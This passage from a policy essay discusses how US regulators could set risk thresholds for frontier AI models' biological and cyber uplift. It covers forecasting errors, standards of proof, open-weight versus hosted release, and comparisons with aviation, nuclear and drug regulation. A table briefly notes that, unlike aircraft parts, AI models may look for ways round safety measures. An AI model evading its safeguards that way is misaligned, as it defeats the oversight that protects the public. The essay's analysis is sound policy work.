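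Forecasters also have trouble saying what a test result means. Most participants in the 2025 study expected AI to match the top virology team only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' forecasts then implied a risk of 1.5%. Yet in the later survey by Parry and colleagues, the median forecast was still 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after the forecasters learned that AI had given beginners no clear benefit in the laboratory. The two surveys polled different groups and used slightly different definitions. Even so, a regulator who had written the first forecast into law would have treated the risk as five times the baseline because of a written test.

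The median forecaster expected 27% of people with AI to finish the trial's core laboratory tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists' median forecast was 40%, further off than the superforecasters' 16%. Knowing the biology apparently did not help virologists predict how well beginners would do, although the groups were too small to settle this.

Tests can also understate what a model can do. Most evaluations cover the informational stages of an attack, as Anterola and colleagues point out, but there are no agreed AI tests for the later physical stages, which could have the greatest consequences. Early warnings, like Google's alert thresholds, can partly compensate. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) similarly suggests that developers in a government-run AI program should report capabilities well below the level that would require a pause.

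Secrecy adds a different kind of uncertainty, because intelligence agencies may know about failed plots that would improve the estimate of attempted attacks, but publishing them could expose sources or help attackers. An agency could still publish its formula, its limit and a range for the final estimate, and let reviewers with security clearances check the secret inputs. Righetti's model is available online with adjustable values, so outsiders can at least see which disagreements about those values would change its estimate.

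### How sure officials should be

Because the estimates are so uncertain, many decisions will depend on whether officials can block any model that has not been shown to be safe or only one that has been shown to be dangerous. The better standard of proof depends on how harmful it would be to block a safe model or allow a dangerous one.

Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would cause $10 billion in expected harm over a year, while withholding the model would cost researchers $1 billion whether or not it was dangerous. Withholding it is worthwhile if there is more than a 10% chance that it is dangerous. Now compare two possible rules:

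- Officials may restrict the model only if it is more likely than not to be dangerous. At a 40% chance, the model stays on the market, with $4 billion in expected harm to protect $1 billion in benefits.
- The developer must show with 95% confidence that the model is safe. At a 7% chance of danger, officials block the model and lose $1 billion in benefits to avoid $700 million in expected harm.

Both rules lead to mistakes, but those under the "shown dangerous" rule cost more here. If the lost benefits were $6 billion instead, the break-even chance would be 60%, and the same rule would be slightly too strict. A law that set one standard of proof for every model would therefore fit some cases badly. Congress could instead tell the agency to consider the cost of both errors and require stronger evidence for harsher restrictions. A short delay for further tests might require only reasonable suspicion,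 while a permanent ban would require much stronger evidence.

Either standard must also define clearly what has to be proved. Anterola and colleagues report that in April 2026 Anthropic described a problem with the wording it then used for its novel-weapons threshold. Read literally, the threshold would already have covered many models, but Anthropic said this reading didn't match the risks the policy was meant to address. When a threshold can be read in two ways, a developer and an agency could look at identical results and each claim to have met its burden of proof.

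The error of releasing a dangerous model can't be undone once its weights are public. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and, as before, would cause $10 billion in harm a year if it is. If the company hosts the model and officials can discover the danger and restrict it within six months, the expected harm is $500 million. If the weights are public and the danger lasts five years, the expected harm is $5 billion. Waiting to publish the weights also has value, because another year of supervised use might show whether the model is dangerous.

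Delaying an open-weight release may also do less harm than delaying a hosted one, because many researchers could use the hosted version in the meantime. They would lose only the benefits of having the weights, such as privacy and the freedom to adapt the model. It therefore makes sense to require stronger evidence of safety before an open-weight release than before a hosted one, unless an equally capable open model already exists.

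Anterola and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the form of release when they modeled cyberattacks. In their estimates, public access to the most capable models exceeded their reference level of $1 billion in added harm per year at every baseline they considered. Whether trusted access exceeded that level depended on how well they assumed the controls work.

### How other regulators set limits

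Regulators in other fields have dealt with some of these problems for decades. The table compares three of them.

| Field | How regulators judge risk | What they can rely on | What doesn't carry over to AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aviation (US) | A one-in-a-billion limit per flight-hour on failures that would prevent a safe landing | Tests of parts and records from many flights | Parts don't look for ways round the safety measures |
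| Nuclear power (UK) | Upper and lower limits on the yearly risk of death for a member of the public | Detailed models of known plants | One plant's risk does not depend on what rival plants can do |
| Medicines (US) | Benefits against side effects for the intended patients | Controlled trials in those patients | Most potential victims of an attack never used the model |

The UK nuclear system is useful because it has more than one limit. According to Koessler and colleagues, a yearly risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between those limits, the operator has to reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Critics find this standard vague and say it can stifle innovation, but it does define where costs enter the decision.

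Limits on individual risk, like those for nuclear plants, can miss the danger of a single catastrophe. The 850 expected deaths in the worked example, spread over about 8 billion people, amount to a yearly risk of about 1 in 10 million per person. That is a tenth of the "broadly acceptable" level for a nuclear plant, even though the deaths would all come at once. Regulators in several industries therefore also set limits for accidents of different sizes, allowing larger ones only at lower probabilities, and a biological limit for AI would need to do the same.

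Drug approval is the closest precedent for the weighing of risks and benefits that a federal framework needs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can accept severe side effects in a cancer drug that it would not accept in a headache pill. But the people who take a drug's risks mostly also receive its benefits, and they can refuse the drug, whereas nobody can opt out of a pandemic. The FDA also judges a drug for a stated use, while a frontier model has thousands of uses, too many to test in trials.

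According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the FDA considers how likely a medical device is to malfunction, how likely a malfunction is to harm a patient, and how many patients are exposed. An AI regulator could likewise consider exposure, since a model is more dangerous when millions of anonymous users have access to it than when a few thousand verified users do. But the harm from a model may not grow roughly in proportion to the number of users, as it does with a faulty device, because a single malicious user could cause most of it.

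### Limits proposed for AI

Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. They argue that a common unit, such as expected deaths, would let officials treat biological and cyber risks consistently. Setting the limit in advance would make it harder for a company to decide after a bad result that the risk was acceptable. But the limit would also give the company a reason to produce a low estimate, so someone else should check the calculation.

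Righetti's laboratory test illustrates this approach. Under the risk model's assumptions, a 10-point increase in graduates' success, combined with competent attack plans, adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. An agency that considered this unacceptable could use those two results as its capability threshold. It could also set a lower threshold, since the risk becomes substantial well before an AI model reaches those results.

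California's 50-casualty threshold for catastrophic risk is a possible reference point, but Anterola and colleagues warn that a figure for one incident differs from expected harm over a year. If officials still used 50 expected deaths a year as a limit, a model would reach it by raising the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people by 0.05 percentage points. The estimate for the hypothetical model with the 1.5-fold improvement would equal that limit, but its uncertainty interval would extend far above and below it.

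A single risk limit therefore fits the available evidence poorly. Two limits, as in UK nuclear regulation, would work better. Officials would block a release above the upper limit whatever its benefits and allow one below the lower limit with ordinary safeguards. Between the limits, they would weigh the benefits and require any further safeguard that was worth its cost. The limits would have to be far apart because estimates of the risk are so uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic runs from 0.15% to about 13%, a factor of roughly 90. The UK's nuclear limits are a factor of 100 apart.

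Choosing the limits means deciding what risks the public will accept, which can't be determined by testing. Koessler and colleagues note that US nuclear regulators consulted the public when they developed their safety goals. An AI agency could do the same, because people can debate how much risk to accept without seeing the secret information behind a particular estimate.
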